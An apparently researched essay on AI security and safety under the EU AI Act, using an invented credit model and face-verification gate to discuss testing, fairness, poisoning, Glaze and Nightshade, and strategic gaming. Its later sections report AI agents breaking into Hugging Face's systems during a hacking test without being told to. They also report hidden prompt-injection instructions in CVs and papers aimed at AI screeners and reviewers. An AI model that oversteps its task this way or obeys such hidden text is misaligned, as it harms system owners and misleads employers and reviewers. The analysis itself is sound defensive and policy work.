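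If prEN 18282 takes this route, a serious gap found by an expert in the summer of 2026 may remain in the first edition. The process has also drawn criticism from the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

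### The postponed deadlines

The lack of standards was one reason for postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for credit models and other systems in listed areas of use from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act's core requirements did not change, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

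Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Even if prEN 18282 appears on 12 January 2027, providers of credit models will have less than eleven months to apply it, and the Commission's review will take up part of that time.

Many existing systems will escape the duties for longer. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A lender could therefore keep using a 2027 credit model that nobody has tested with an adaptive attack. If adding a defence counts as a significant change, the rule might even discourage the provider from adding one.

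This postponement does not affect the duties in Article 55. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. As of October 2026, it had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission instead refers developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

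### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's 2023 framework covers many of the same attacks as Article 15, but it is voluntary, and organisations decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. In January 2025, the UK government also published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification and an accompanying guide on the code. The AI Standards Hub explains that these became the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to end of life, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.

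| Instrument | Applies to | Binding? | Who decides how much resistance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider, subject to review by regulators |
| AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, since August 2025 | The provider, subject to review by the Commission |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | High-risk systems, and others by choice | No | The provider, using the standard's criteria |
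| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | No | The organisation |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | AI systems generally | No | The organisation |

EN 304 223 is finished, so a provider that cannot wait for prEN 18282 can use it now. However, it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not listed it for that purpose. A lender can still make it binding on a supplier by contract. The contract should also specify which attacks to test and the pass marks, since a supplier can follow a baseline standard and still sell a model that fails against a determined forger.

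### A testable requirement for a face-verification gate

Suppose the lender's data centre has a gate at its entrance. An employee presents a badge, a model compares a camera image of her face with the stored photograph of the badge's owner, and the gate opens if the two are similar enough. The gate must resist the attack Sharif and colleagues demonstrated, in which an attacker wears printed eyeglass frames to impersonate someone else.

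This gate is not a high-risk biometric system under the Act, which exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The lender can still choose to follow prEN 18282, which allows for such use. With illustrative numbers, its requirement might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has a stolen badge and wants to enter as its owner. They can wear glasses, make-up or printed patterns, but cannot edit the camera's images or the stored photographs. They have a copy of the model and know how the gate works. |
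| Measure | The developer trains the model on attacks with printed patterns. A second, infrared camera checks the face. The gate blocks a badge after three failed attempts. |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 per cent of attackers get in within three attempts, with 95 per cent confidence. At least 98 per cent of honest employees get in within three attempts. |
| Adaptive test | Testers get the model's parameters, full details of the measures and six weeks to design an attack on the whole gate. They first show that their attack works with the measures switched off. |
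| Retest date | Every twelve months, before any change to the model, cameras or lighting goes live, and within 30 days of a published attack on a similar gate. |
| Fallback | If the gate refuses someone or a camera fails, the gate stays shut and a guard checks the person. If the gate fails a retest, a guard checks everyone until it passes. |

The 1 per cent limit applies to a visit of up to three attempts, because an attacker who fails once will probably try again. To support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, the lender needs 299 test attackers and no successes, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. It could instead plan for 473 attackers and allow one success. It has to choose between these plans before the test starts, because adding attackers in response to a success would invalidate the stated confidence.

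Each test attempt should also come from a different person. Twenty testers who each make 15 visits produce 300 results, but success at impersonation varied greatly between wearers in the original experiments. If 14 per cent of people could get through the gate, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the twenty testers could (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A twenty-person test is cheaper and may still find a weakness, but it cannot support the 1 per cent claim.

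Without a limit on refusing honest employees, a gate that never opened would pass. The limit can also be used to work out how many staff the fallback needs. With 2,000 entries a day, a gate that just meets the limit sends 40 honest employees to the guard.

Testing the attack with the measures switched off shows whether it works without them. If the patterned glasses do not fool the unprotected model, their failure at the protected gate is not evidence that the measures work.

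The fallback must also withstand attack. If the gate opened whenever a camera failed, an attacker could get in by covering the lens. The gate must stay shut to people entering but let people out in a fire. A guard is a good fallback for this attack because the glasses are designed to fool the model, and the wearer still looks nothing like the badge's owner to a person.

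## Protecting the system and protecting the people it decides about

The requirement for the face-verification gate limits both how many impostors it admits and how many honest employees it turns away. The lender's credit model needs both kinds of limit too. But unlike an employee at the gate, an honest applicant whom the model refuses can't ask a guard for help, and the lender may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

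### Two credit models with opposite faults

Suppose the lender is choosing between two versions of its model. Version A relies heavily on ten years of bank records, which are hard to forge, but which people who recently moved to the country do not have. Version B relies more on the income and job that applicants state on the form. The lender tests both versions on 1,000 creditworthy long-term residents, 1,000 creditworthy newcomers, and 300 forged applications from people who would not repay. In these invented results, the faults are opposite:

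| Test result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among creditworthy residents | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Refusals among creditworthy newcomers | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Approvals among forged applications | 0 of 300 | 240 of 300 (80%) |

Each version refuses 200 of the 2,000 creditworthy applicants, so the overall rate shows no difference between them. But version A is three times as likely to refuse a creditworthy newcomer as a creditworthy resident. With version B, a forger who alters one field, such as income, usually gets a loan.

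The forgery test cannot reveal version A's fault, because every application in it should be refused. Comparing error rates between the groups cannot reveal version B's fault, because it uses only honest applications. The lender needs both tests, with a separate pass mark for each.

Wrongful refusals are also harder to count than the table suggests, because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can test the model on past borrowers, but they all passed an earlier review, so they may not be typical of applicants. It can also lend to a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, accepting some losses to learn how many repay.

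A lender can also miss such a gap when its test includes too few people from one group. If the test included only 20 creditworthy newcomers, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that version A refused at most one of them. Their refusal rate would then look no higher than the residents' 5 per cent.

### The two protections compared

| | Protecting the system | Protecting the people it decides about |
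|---|---|---|
| Where the harm starts | With someone who alters the inputs, the training data or the model | With the data, the design, or the way staff use the model |
| Whether anyone intends it | Yes | Usually not, although an owner can discriminate on purpose |
| Who benefits from the protection | The lender first, then anyone an attack would hurt | Applicants, especially in groups with higher error rates |
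| What testers measure | The worst case, when an adversary chooses the input | Error rates on ordinary cases, compared across people and groups |
| Whether secrecy or disclosure helps | Secrecy about weaknesses helps, at least for a time | Disclosure of reasons and error rates helps |
| Remedy | Repair the flaw, shut out the attacker, restore a clean model | Explain the decision, reconsider it and correct it |
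| Who can complain | Mainly the lender, to the police or its supplier | The applicant, to the lender, a regulator or a court |

The measurements differ because of who chooses the inputs. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker may be able to cause a failure on every attempt, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times. A lender with 200,000 honest applications a year would see such an accident about once every five years and could reasonably ignore it, unless a forger had discovered which application causes the failure.

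The worst case is much less useful for judging how a model treats honest applicants. Every credit model wrongly refuses somebody, so the worst outcome for an honest applicant is the same under versions A and B, and under any other version. She cares how likely a wrongful refusal is, and whether it is more likely for people like her.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for the difference over secrecy. Qi and colleagues report that the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. A lender similarly worries about explaining its decisions. If it tells applicants that it refuses people who have been in their jobs for less than two years, some will lie about their start dates. It can still give the reason if it checks start dates with employers.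 Keeping the model secret is a weak defence anyway, since a rival can work out a simple formula from its answers.

The two failures need different remedies because repairing a model does not undo its past decisions. Once the lender blocks a forgery that fooled version B, the next forger has to find another method. But if the lender corrects version A, the 150 newcomers still have no loans until somebody reopens their cases. *Security-First AI* (2025) accordingly includes remedies for failures in AI safety but not in AI security, which it treats as protection from attack and corruption.

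Legal responsibility may also differ. Qi and colleagues describe the law in the United States as unsettled. A company that releases a model with no safeguards could be liable for the harm the model does. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately got around the safeguards, a court might find that the user caused the harm rather than the company. The person harmed could therefore have a weaker claim because an adversary was involved, even though her injury is the same.

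The law distinguishes between complainants less sharply than the table does. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the EU AI Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces it. A charity could complain about version A's refusals, and a worried borrower could complain about version B's weakness to forgery. In practice, both would struggle to find the evidence. A newcomer knows about her own refusal, but only someone with records of many applications can see that newcomers are refused three times as often.

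### Both protections in one law

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the credit model to resist attack. Most of the duties that protect applicants are in other articles, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds more.

| Provision | Who has to act | What an applicant gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 (data) | Provider | A model whose data the provider has checked for bias |
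| AI Act, Article 13 (transparency) | Provider | Better-informed staff at the lender |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Provider and deployer | A person who can overrule the model |
| AI Act, Article 27 (impact assessment) | Deployer | A check on likely harms before first use |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | Deployer | An explanation of her own decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 (automated decisions) | Whoever makes the decision | Human review and a chance to contest the decision |
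| AI Act, Article 15(5) (resistance to attack) | Provider | Indirect protection from other people's attacks |

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the lender will use the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The provider of version A would have to notice that its data contain few newcomers with long bank records. But the article sets no limit on the gap in error rates, so the provider has to judge, with discrimination law in mind, whether 5 and 15 per cent are too far apart.

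To compare groups, the provider also has to know who belongs to each. The GDPR normally forbids organisations to process certain sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) extends this permission to deployers, on the ground that correcting bias is a "substantial public interest". A lender that uses this permission to check its model for bias then holds a record of its applicants' ethnic origins, so protecting applicants from bias also requires it to secure that record against attackers.

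*Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The information goes to the lender's staff. The article gives applicants no right of their own, and they benefit only if the staff use the information well.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Suppose a loan officer reviews all 150 of version A's wrongful refusals of newcomers but overturns only one in ten. Then 15 people get loans and 135 still don't, although the lender can truthfully say that a person reviewed every case.

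Warning the officer about automation bias may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts most of the responsibility on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider cannot do much about a lender that gives each officer two minutes per file. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording every case in which staff overrule the system and using the pattern in those cases to improve it. For version A, a high share of newcomers among the overruled refusals would be an early sign of the gap. The officer might notice ten applications naming an employer that nobody has heard of, so human oversight can also help against adversaries.

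Article 27 applies to only some deployers, but the law firm Freshfields notes that these include users of creditworthiness systems. The lender must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain, including the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and the arrangements for complaints. The lender must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment is the duty most likely to make a lender look for version A's fault, because no single applicant can find it. But the lender does the assessment itself, and FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, warns that self-assessments work only when well-resourced independent bodies oversee them.

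Article 86 gives an applicant the right to ask the lender to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the lender must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the lender does not have to change the decision.

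GDPR Article 22 goes further for a narrower set of decisions, giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. A lender that relies on that exception must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

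If a loan officer considers the model's estimate but makes the decision herself, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, while Article 86 of the AI Act still can. The EU's Court of Justice reduced this difference in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it is likely to have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

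The GDPR also matters more for now because it already applies. For credit models, the AI Act's duties in Articles 10, 13, 14 and 27 start on 2 December 2027, as does the duty to resist attack. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right it gives may have applied since August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part, and a lender could argue that until they apply there is no high-risk system to explain. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

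Even when individual rights apply, they are not enough to protect people. A newcomer who asks why version A refused her will probably hear that her bank records are too short. That explanation is true, and a resident with short records would hear the same, but neither would learn about the gap in error rates. To find it, either the provider must examine its data or the lender must carry out an impact assessment.

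### Safety and security

Researchers often call this the contrast between "AI safety" and "AI security". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm, even when a system's inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and security as withstanding intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. By this definition, a medical system has a safety problem if it misreads an X-ray because of a blemish in the image, and a security problem if it does so because somebody poisoned the training data.

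They illustrate why the division matters with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To protect it from noise on the line, Alice calculates a short number, called a checksum, from the message and sends both. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows the message has changed. This fails against an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum to match. Alice therefore needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Likewise, a lender can catch a mistyped income by checking that the monthly and yearly figures agree, but a forger will make them agree. A digital signature from the employer would expose both the typing error and the forgery.

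The analogy works less well for unfairness. In that example, the secret key detects accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. But no signature would show that version A refuses too many newcomers, because nothing in their applications has changed. "Unintended harm" thus includes noise, which some security measures also deal with, and unequal treatment, which they do not.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by what needs protection. Safety aims to prevent harm that a system does to the world around it, and security aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. *For Policy's Sake*, an essay on AI regulation, makes nearly the same distinction, between harm caused by a system's internal behaviour and threats from outsiders who exploit it.

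The two ways of dividing the field agree on a forged payslip and on version A's refusals, but they can disagree when the owner is at fault. Suppose the lender deliberately sets its model to refuse people from one ethnic group. This harm falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of safety because it is intentional, and outside their definition of security because nobody has attacked the model. Asking what needs protection gives a clearer answer, since the applicants plainly need protection from the system and its owner. Discrimination law covers them whatever researchers call the problem.

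The terms "safety" and "security" have no agreed usage. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety risk, and Qi and colleagues cite one definition that makes safety a part of security. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) found that experts agreed on what AI security means but used "safety" more loosely.

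The names can affect which problems get attention. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) acknowledged that a new name may change nothing, but warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Axios mentioned that a narrower approach might leave out bias in AI decisions.

People can also attend to safety and neglect security. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 report by Meta on its Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. They also note that American medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. A regulator that wants both protections should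 therefore name both, as the EU AI Act does.

### Attacks that harm bystanders

Securing an AI system often protects people other than its owner. If an attacker makes a self-driving car fail to recognise pedestrians, the target is the car's software, but a pedestrian gets hurt. If somebody poisons the data behind a diagnostic system, patients receive the wrong treatment while the hospital's computers seem to work normally. Those patients are decision subjects, and they need better security from the hospital.

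Qi and colleagues describe such cases as a chain that begins with a security failure and ends in the kind of harm that safety is meant to prevent, so security is often a precondition of safety. A speaker in *The AI Security Landscape* makes the stronger claim that "you can't be safe if you're not secure". This is right about harm that an attacker could cause, but a secure system can still be unsafe, as version A shows.

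Under EU law, cybersecurity also includes protecting people, not only machines. Nolte and colleagues quote the EU Cybersecurity Act's definition, which covers the users of a system and "other persons affected by cyberthreats". A refused applicant could be one of those persons. Suppose the dishonest clerk at the data supplier holds a grudge against one neighbourhood and adds records of invented borrowers from there who never repay. The lender trains its model on the false records, and the model starts refusing creditworthy people from that neighbourhood.

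The people refused would be in the same position as version A's newcomers, and could not tell from their letters whether the cause was an attack or a careless choice of data. Comparing error rates by neighbourhood could reveal the gap in both cases if the test records were genuine, but the repairs differ. After an attack, the lender has to trace and remove the false records and prevent the clerk from adding more. Version A's records are all true, so the lender has to find other evidence that newcomers will repay, such as rent payments.

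Conversely, protecting the lender can help honest applicants who never face an attack. If forgers regularly obtain loans from version B, the lender may raise interest rates to cover its losses, and borrowers who repay their loans will pay more. They would benefit from a robust model even though version B's equal error rates treat them fairly.

### When the attackers are AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents in a test of their hacking abilities. As far as is publicly known, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

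The attackers in this breach were agents, not people, so "protecting AI from people" does not describe it. "Protecting people from AI" fits only a little better, because the agents were targeting another company's computers and not making decisions about anyone.

Classifying the breach by intent gives a different answer for each company. For OpenAI, it looks like a safety failure, since its agents caused harm that nobody at the company intended. For Hugging Face, it was a security failure, because the agents got past defences that should have kept intruders out. Hugging Face had to repair the same weaknesses whether or not an agent can intend anything, which philosophers may dispute. OpenAI had to restrict what its agents could reach.

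A year earlier, Lin and colleagues gave hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders as examples of adversaries. These are all people, as in most threat models. A company that relies on such a list should add AI agents acting on nobody's orders. It cannot assume that these agents will want money, fear arrest or give up when an attack is no longer worth a person's time.

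## When the person resisting the system is the one it decides about

A loan applicant who believes a credit model treats people like her unfairly can complain or try to get around the model. If she tries to get around it, she becomes an adversary, and measures that stop fraudsters will often stop her too.

### A protester's mask and a robber's mask

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that training a face recognition system to recognise partly covered faces makes it better at identifying both protesters and bank robbers, because it cannot tell which of the two a masked person is. They conclude that securing a system has political effects, because it takes options away from people who had little say in how the system is used. In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being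 deceived", and Albert and colleagues asked who the agency expected to deceive it.

Albert and colleagues describe legitimate uses for three attacks. A person could use membership inference to find out whether a company trained a face-recognition model on her photograph, which might help her decide whether she can sue. Photographers could alter their pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software does not identify the people in them. Outsiders could use attacks that recover information from a credit model to check whether it relies on race or gender. They think this may be one of the few ways to find out.

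The three uses are not equally practical. Membership inference gives a probability, which is weak evidence in court. Altered photographs stay online, where anyone can later try better software on them. Recovering a simple credit model takes few queries, and an auditor could see at once from the copy whether gender had its own weight. To check whether the model used addresses as a stand-in for race, the auditor would also have to run the copy on many applications from each group.

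Albert and colleagues then imagine how a contest between protesters and a government might escalate. The protesters cover their faces, and the government adopts software that recognises partly covered ones. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the government hardens its models with a published toolkit. The protesters put on printed eyeglass frames like those Sharif and colleagues tested, and the government stops using face recognition and identifies people by their irises or walk instead.

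They admit that this may seem far-fetched. The scenario also doesn't show that evasion causes the escalation, since a government that wants to track people has reasons to adopt gait recognition anyway. But the harm they identify is real. Few people can change how they walk, whereas anyone can take off a pair of glasses, and gait recognition also tracks people who never resisted the old system.

They propose that vendors refuse to harden systems for customers who are likely to use them to violate human rights, and that vendors build in logging and automatic shut-off. They acknowledge that it has been hard to restrain the spyware industry with voluntary measures. A legal limit on face recognition at protests would protect people better than a fragile system does, because a fragile system protects only those who know how to fool it, including some robbers.

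### What researchers wrote about their own work

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement on the social consequences of their work. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined the statements in 88 papers on attacks and defences. Sixty-two statements treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for, 11 did not, and 15 were unclear. Thirty-eight described attackers as bad and defenders as good, eight rejected that view, and 42 expressed no opinion.

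The study concludes that most of these researchers hold both assumptions. Its figures support this for the assumption that robustness is good, but fewer than half of the researchers expressed the view that attackers are bad. The statements are also weak evidence of what the researchers believe, since 58 of the 88 mainly restated the paper's conclusions. The study also left out papers on membership inference, and researchers in that area may be more inclined to think about the people in the data. It does show that few researchers asked whether a particular system ought to resist attack.

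### Borrowers who retrain the lender's model

In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) propose "protective optimisation technologies", tools that let people affected by a system change its results from outside, without the owner's cooperation. Their examples include software that helps job applicants edit their CVs to pass automated screening, and Uber drivers' practice of switching off the app together to push up fares.

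They tested one such tool on a simulated lender, using 1,000 loan records from Germany. The lender's model wrongly refused some applicants who had little money in the bank but would have repaid. Sympathetic borrowers then took out and repaid loans that a program had chosen to influence the model when the lender retrained it. Ten extra loans, equal to 1.25 per cent of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group by nine, or by seven when unrelated new loans also entered the data.

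This poisoning attack uses only true records, so checking them against bank payments, which would expose the dishonest clerk's invented borrowers, would find nothing wrong. The lender still loses, because the retrained model also approved more people who would not repay, especially from the seventh loan onwards. Kulynych and colleagues add that the borrowers may also lose if the new loans are expensive enough to leave them poorer.

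The tool also assumes that the group has a good idea of the lender's training data and includes people with suitable backgrounds who can afford to borrow. Few disadvantaged applicants could organise such a group.

Protecting one group can shift the harm to another. In a second simulation, Kulynych and colleagues worked out where the town of Leonia, New Jersey, should slow traffic to stop the navigation app Waze from sending drivers through its streets. With no changes, the app would divert drivers once traffic on the highway fell to about 31 miles an hour. If the town could make journeys along chosen streets take up to 75 per cent longer, the app would not divert drivers until highway traffic fell to 19 miles an hour. But residents would also have to drive more slowly, and the traffic would probably go through another town.

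### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists who object to image generators are in a similar position to decision subjects, although the system does not decide anything about them. They cannot change the system, and they may lose work because of it. Someone with about 20 pictures and an ordinary graphics card can adapt an image generator to an artist's style in under 20 minutes.

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a free tool that slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it. The alteration works like an adversarial example. A person sees almost the same picture, but the part of the generator that extracts visual features detects a different style, so a model adapted to the altered pictures learns the wrong style. Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 artists, and 93 per cent of those who judged the results rated the protection successful. The figure was 87.2 per cent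 when an artist had protected only a quarter of their online pictures.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, got much worse results for Glaze and two similar tools. They imitated ten artists from both protected and unprotected pictures, then asked paid participants which imitations were better. People would choose the imitation from protected pictures half the time if a tool had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

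| Imitation made from protected pictures | How often people preferred it to one made from unprotected pictures |
|---|---|
| If the tool worked perfectly | about 0% |
| Glaze, as implied by its developers' own evaluation | at most 10% |
| Glaze, with no attempt to remove the protection | 30% |
| Each of the three tools, after cleaning with ordinary image software | above 40% for the typical artist |
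| If the tool had no effect | 50% |

The 30 per cent figure is the most damaging, because the imitators had only used a different, widely available training program. The volunteers were not artists, and most artists were reluctant to take part, but Hönig and colleagues reasonably reply that an artist's customers are not usually artists either. Protection also varied a lot between artists, who could not use the tools to check how well their own work was protected.

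Glaze's developers released a new version that resists these methods. The new version does not protect pictures already online, since an imitator can keep the old copies. An artist has to choose a defence first, and the imitator can then take years to find an attack that beats it. Developers of image classifiers also face adaptive attacks, but they can replace a weak model.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory as Glaze, is meant to deter companies from collecting pictures without permission. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe in *Nightshade* how it alters pictures so that a model trained on ones labelled "car", for example, learns to draw cows. An image generator may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but the poisoned ones only have to outweigh the true ones for a single subject. Only about 0.1 per cent of the captions in one large dataset mention a dog, and most other subjects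 are rarer. In tests on a leading generator of the time, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a subject, and attacks on 250 different subjects left the generator unable to produce meaningful images of anything.

A developer can now detect these pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a program on examples made with the public tools. It identified 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and then removed the alterations. It also worked against Glaze. A developer can therefore clean the flagged pictures and use them, rather than discarding them, which would give the artists what they wanted.

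Removing protection may not require a specialised program. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) tested a general image-editing model against Mist, another tool that Hönig and colleagues had tried. The model scored 74.6 per cent on the study's measure of success, while an attack designed to remove such protection scored 48.2 per cent.

People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*. The tools may still stop careless imitators, but an artist who posts more work because she trusts the tools could end up worse off than if she had never used them.

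### Raising the pass mark

Applicants can also change what a model sees without any special software. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues treat this as a game with two moves. The institution announces a rule f, which gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Each applicant, whose true details are x, then submits the details x′ that maximise

V · f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where V is what approval is worth to her and c is the cost of changing x to x′. The institution knows that applicants will do this and chooses f to make as few mistakes as possible about their true details. Hardt and colleagues show that a program can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the costs have a certain simple form, but that the problem is computationally intractable for costs in general.

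Suppose the lender gives each applicant a score, and those with a true score of 50 or more are creditworthy. A loan is worth 100 euros to each applicant. Some have an adviser who can inflate their score for 10 euros a point, so they will add at most 10 points. Others pay 20 euros a point and will add at most 5. The rest add nothing, because they are honest or don't know how.

| Pass mark | Lowest true score approved, if the applicant can add 10 | If she can add 5 | If she adds nothing |
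|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 55 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

With a pass mark of 50, the lender approves people with true scores as low as 40. If it raises the mark to 60, nobody with a true score below 50 gets a loan, and the rule is exactly right for applicants who can add 10 points. But the lender then refuses a creditworthy applicant with a true score of 52 who can add only 5 points, because she reaches only 57. It also refuses an honest applicant with a true score of 58, unless she starts inflating her score. No single pass mark is right for applicants who can add 10 points, those who can add 5, and those who add none.

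In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues call the cost to such people the social burden, meaning the average amount a qualified person would have to spend to get approved. For example, four qualified applicants with true scores of 52, 56, 60 and 64 would spend nothing if the pass mark were 50. If it were 60, they would need 8, 4, 0 and 0 extra points, or 3 on average. The social burden would then be 30 euros if each point cost 10 euros, and 60 euros if each cost 20.

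Milli and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the social burden rises when an institution makes its rule more accurate in this way. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, either because its members find it harder to change their details or because their scores start lower.

The proof concerns changes to the decision rule. A lender can instead take incomes from tax records, which makes lying harder and lets it leave the pass mark at 50. The model also counts every change an applicant makes as gaming, although an applicant who pays off a credit card before applying has become a better risk. A lender that treats her like a forger discourages applicants from paying off debt, which it should want them to do.

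### Hidden text in CVs and papers

Job applicants have adapted quickly to screening by language models. Some put instructions or lists of skills in their CVs in white letters on a white background, which software can read but people can't see. The New York Times reported in *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It* (2025) that the hiring platform Greenhouse had found such tricks in about 1 per cent of CVs in the first half of that year. The staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10 per cent of the CVs it scanned with AI, or around 100,000 a year. Both figures come from the companies themselves and may count different things, and neither shows how often the trick worked.

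Employers have responded by updating their software to reveal hidden text, and some recruiters reject any applicant who uses it. Such blanket rejection is understandable, but it treats an applicant who hid a false qualification the same as one who repeated her real skills in hidden text because she feared the software would miss them.

Researchers have tried the same thing on reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported 17 papers on a public preprint server with hidden instructions asking AI systems for a favourable review. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. They are a tiny share of the papers on the server, although there may be others Nikkei didn't find. One professor defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who let AI do their work.

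The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected that defence the same month in its *Statement about subversive hidden LLM prompts*. It called a hidden request for a good review scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models for their reviews. It compared the request to a bribe, which an author is wrong to offer even if the reviewer is forbidden to take it. But it accepted hidden text that only tests whether a reviewer is using AI.

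In 2026 the conference ran such a test itself by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The instructions told any language model to include certain phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers it had caught breaking a promise not to use language models. The conference used the same method as the dishonest authors for a different purpose. A language model that ignored all hidden text would have defeated both the authors' trick and the conference's test, just as better face recognition identifies protesters as well as robbers.

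### Who counts as an unauthorised third party

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties". A job applicant who hides text in her CV is presumably a third party, since she is neither the provider nor the deployer, but whether she is unauthorised depends on what the word means. If it means having no permission to use the system at all, she is authorised, because the employer asked for the CV. It could also mean having no permission to use the system in this particular way.

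The second reading is more plausible because the article's list of attacks includes adversarial examples, which people with ordinary access can submit. That reading still leaves some cases in doubt.

| What the person does | Is the information true? | Unauthorised on the second reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off a credit card before applying | Yes | No |
| Uploads a forged payslip | No | Yes |
| Hides instructions to the screening software in a CV | The facts may be | Probably |
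| Takes out and repays loans to change the model | Yes | Unclear |
| Sends invented applications to test for discrimination | No | Yes, unless the lender agreed |

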